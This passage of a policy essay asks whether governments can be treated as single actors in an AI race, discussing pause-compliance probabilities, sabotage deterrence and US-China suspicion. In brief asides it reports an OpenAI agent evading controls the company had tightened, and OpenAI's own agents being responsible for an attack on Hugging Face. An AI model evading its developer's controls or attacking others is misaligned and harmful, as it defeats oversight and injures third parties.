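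The result depends heavily on who counts as a team. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, a race between two governments gives *s* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If each country instead has five companies that choose their own safety levels, making ten teams, *s* falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Companies from the same country may mind each other's success less, which would reduce the danger. If *e* is 0.5 for all ten teams, the chance is 80%. Treating each country as one team can therefore hide most of the competition, although these percentages are not forecasts.

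*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, relies on states more directly. They argue that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They say fear of sabotage should therefore deter every state from trying, and they call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

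Sabotage would work on a data centre regardless of who ran it. For deterrence to work, the threatened government must take the threat seriously and also be able to stop its own companies, and the US government has no clear legal power to do that. A Chinese threat could therefore alarm the White House without stopping a company's AI project.

Some recent work gives companies and governments separate roles. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, and found that players had difficulty aligning corporate interests with national ones. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a joint committee of company leaders and officials makes the crucial American decisions, while China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. In reality, the Chinese state bought 0.28% of DeepSeek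 around that time.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies use talk of an AI race to avoid oversight and politicians use it because it is a simple story. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If Abiri is right, lobbying may partly explain what looks like a national decision to race. The warning may be true even though it serves the companies' interests, but officials have good reason to seek evidence from other sources.

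### A promise to pause

The number of companies a government must control affects how likely it is to keep an international agreement. Suppose the US government promises that its five leading developers will pause training larger models. If each developer complies independently with probability *p*, all five comply with probability *p*⁵, which is 0.59 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.95 when *p* is 0.99.

If a government made a promise on behalf of five companies, and each was 90 percent likely to comply, the government would break its promise about two times in five. If Washington and Beijing each made such a promise for five companies, the chance that both promises held would be 35 percent. It would rise to 90 percent if each company were 99 percent likely to comply. A foreign government that regarded the United States as one actor might take a single company's breach as proof that Washington had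 lied.

Companies would not decide independently, however, because they would face the same penalties, talk to the same officials and watch one another. In the extreme case, all five would reach the same conclusion about whether the government was serious, so there would be a 90% chance that all complied and a 10% chance that all cheated. If no two companies ever cheated at the same time, the chance of full compliance would be 50%. So if each company is 90% reliable, the chance of full compliance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

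Coordinated behaviour makes full compliance more likely but failures much worse, since all five companies could abandon the pause together. The probabilities would also change over time. A company gains more from cheating while its rivals are paused, and once it is caught, the others have less reason to wait. Governments can discourage cheating with inspections and heavy penalties.

The calculation also treats each company as a single actor, which may be wrong. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent evaded controls that the company had spent the summer tightening. A company could sincerely agree to a pause, and an employee or one of its own AI systems could still break it.

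### Does a crisis make a state act as one?

The best defence of the unitary assumption is that governments act as one in an emergency. Allison accepted much of this, writing that a decision by a small group of men facing "ultimate threat to the nation" was the ideal case for the rational policy model. He chose the Cuban missile crisis partly for that reason. If organisations and internal politics affected decisions even in that crisis, they probably mattered more in ordinary times.

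Even in that crisis, leaders did not control everything done in their name. On 27 October 1962, while President Kennedy was trying to avoid any provocation, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine mission near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flight for reconnaissance before an attack.

An AI crisis might unite officials without giving them control of the companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, even OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. A president and his advisers could therefore have agreed completely and still not known what to order.

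A quick decision is not evidence that a state acted as one actor, either. Washington stopped Fable 5 in an evening, but The Cairo Review argues that several agencies were involved and that officials and companies improvised the decision together. In an emergency, the assumption that a state is one actor is most reliable for decisions that leaders can carry out through their own officials, such as closing a port to chips or refusing an export licence. It is much less reliable when leaders need a company's engineers to find a fault or contain a model.

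### When rivals believe it anyway

A false belief about a state can still affect how other states treat it. Pearson and colleagues use the idea of a security dilemma, such as an arms race, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their responses leave the first state less safe too. They argue that, similarly, the Chinese party extended its control over companies mainly out of fear for its own survival, but foreign governments saw a state acquiring new weapons.

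In their account, uncertainty about the boundary between state and firm was enough to cause the reaction without proof that the party controlled any given company, and "regardless of whether such fusion sometimes exists". In 2018 Senator John Cornyn said there was "no real difference" between the security risks of state-owned and private Chinese firms. Congress expanded the review of foreign investments that year to include deals that would not give the buyer control, and Chinese investment in American technology fell almost to zero. Xi Jinping responded to growing protectionism by saying that self-reliance was "not a bad thing".

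Other causes may have contributed. Realists would expect Washington to resist a rising power regardless of how that power organised its companies. American firms facing Chinese competition also had reasons to seek protection, although Pearson and her co-authors note that many US businesses opposed the restrictions. The timing gives their explanation some support. American officials approved two Chinese purchases of semiconductor companies in 2015, but in December 2016 President Obama blocked the sale of the US business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. China had not become much more powerful in that time, but a Chinese government-backed fund was helping to pay for Aixtron, so the suspicion of state involvement was correct in that case.

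Beijing can make the same mistake about American companies. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats advanced AI only as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will read every tie between an American laboratory and the government as evidence of containment. Chinese regulators suspected Nvidia of hiding "backdoors" in the H20 just after the company had spent months lobbying Washington to let it sell the chip. American proposals for location tracking did give the regulators some reason for suspicion.

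Such suspicions can be self-fulfilling. A Chinese company that loses foreign customers and investors because people think it serves the party will depend more on the state for money and contracts. An American company that loses the Chinese market has less reason to oppose export controls.

A company can show its independence by defying its government in public, as Anthropic did when it sued the Pentagon. Reports that Anthropic's engineers were working inside the NSA then made that evidence harder for Beijing to interpret. Chinese companies can hardly offer such evidence, because few would risk an open dispute with the party. Foreign governments therefore struggle to tell a company that willingly serves the Chinese state from one that is only keeping quiet.
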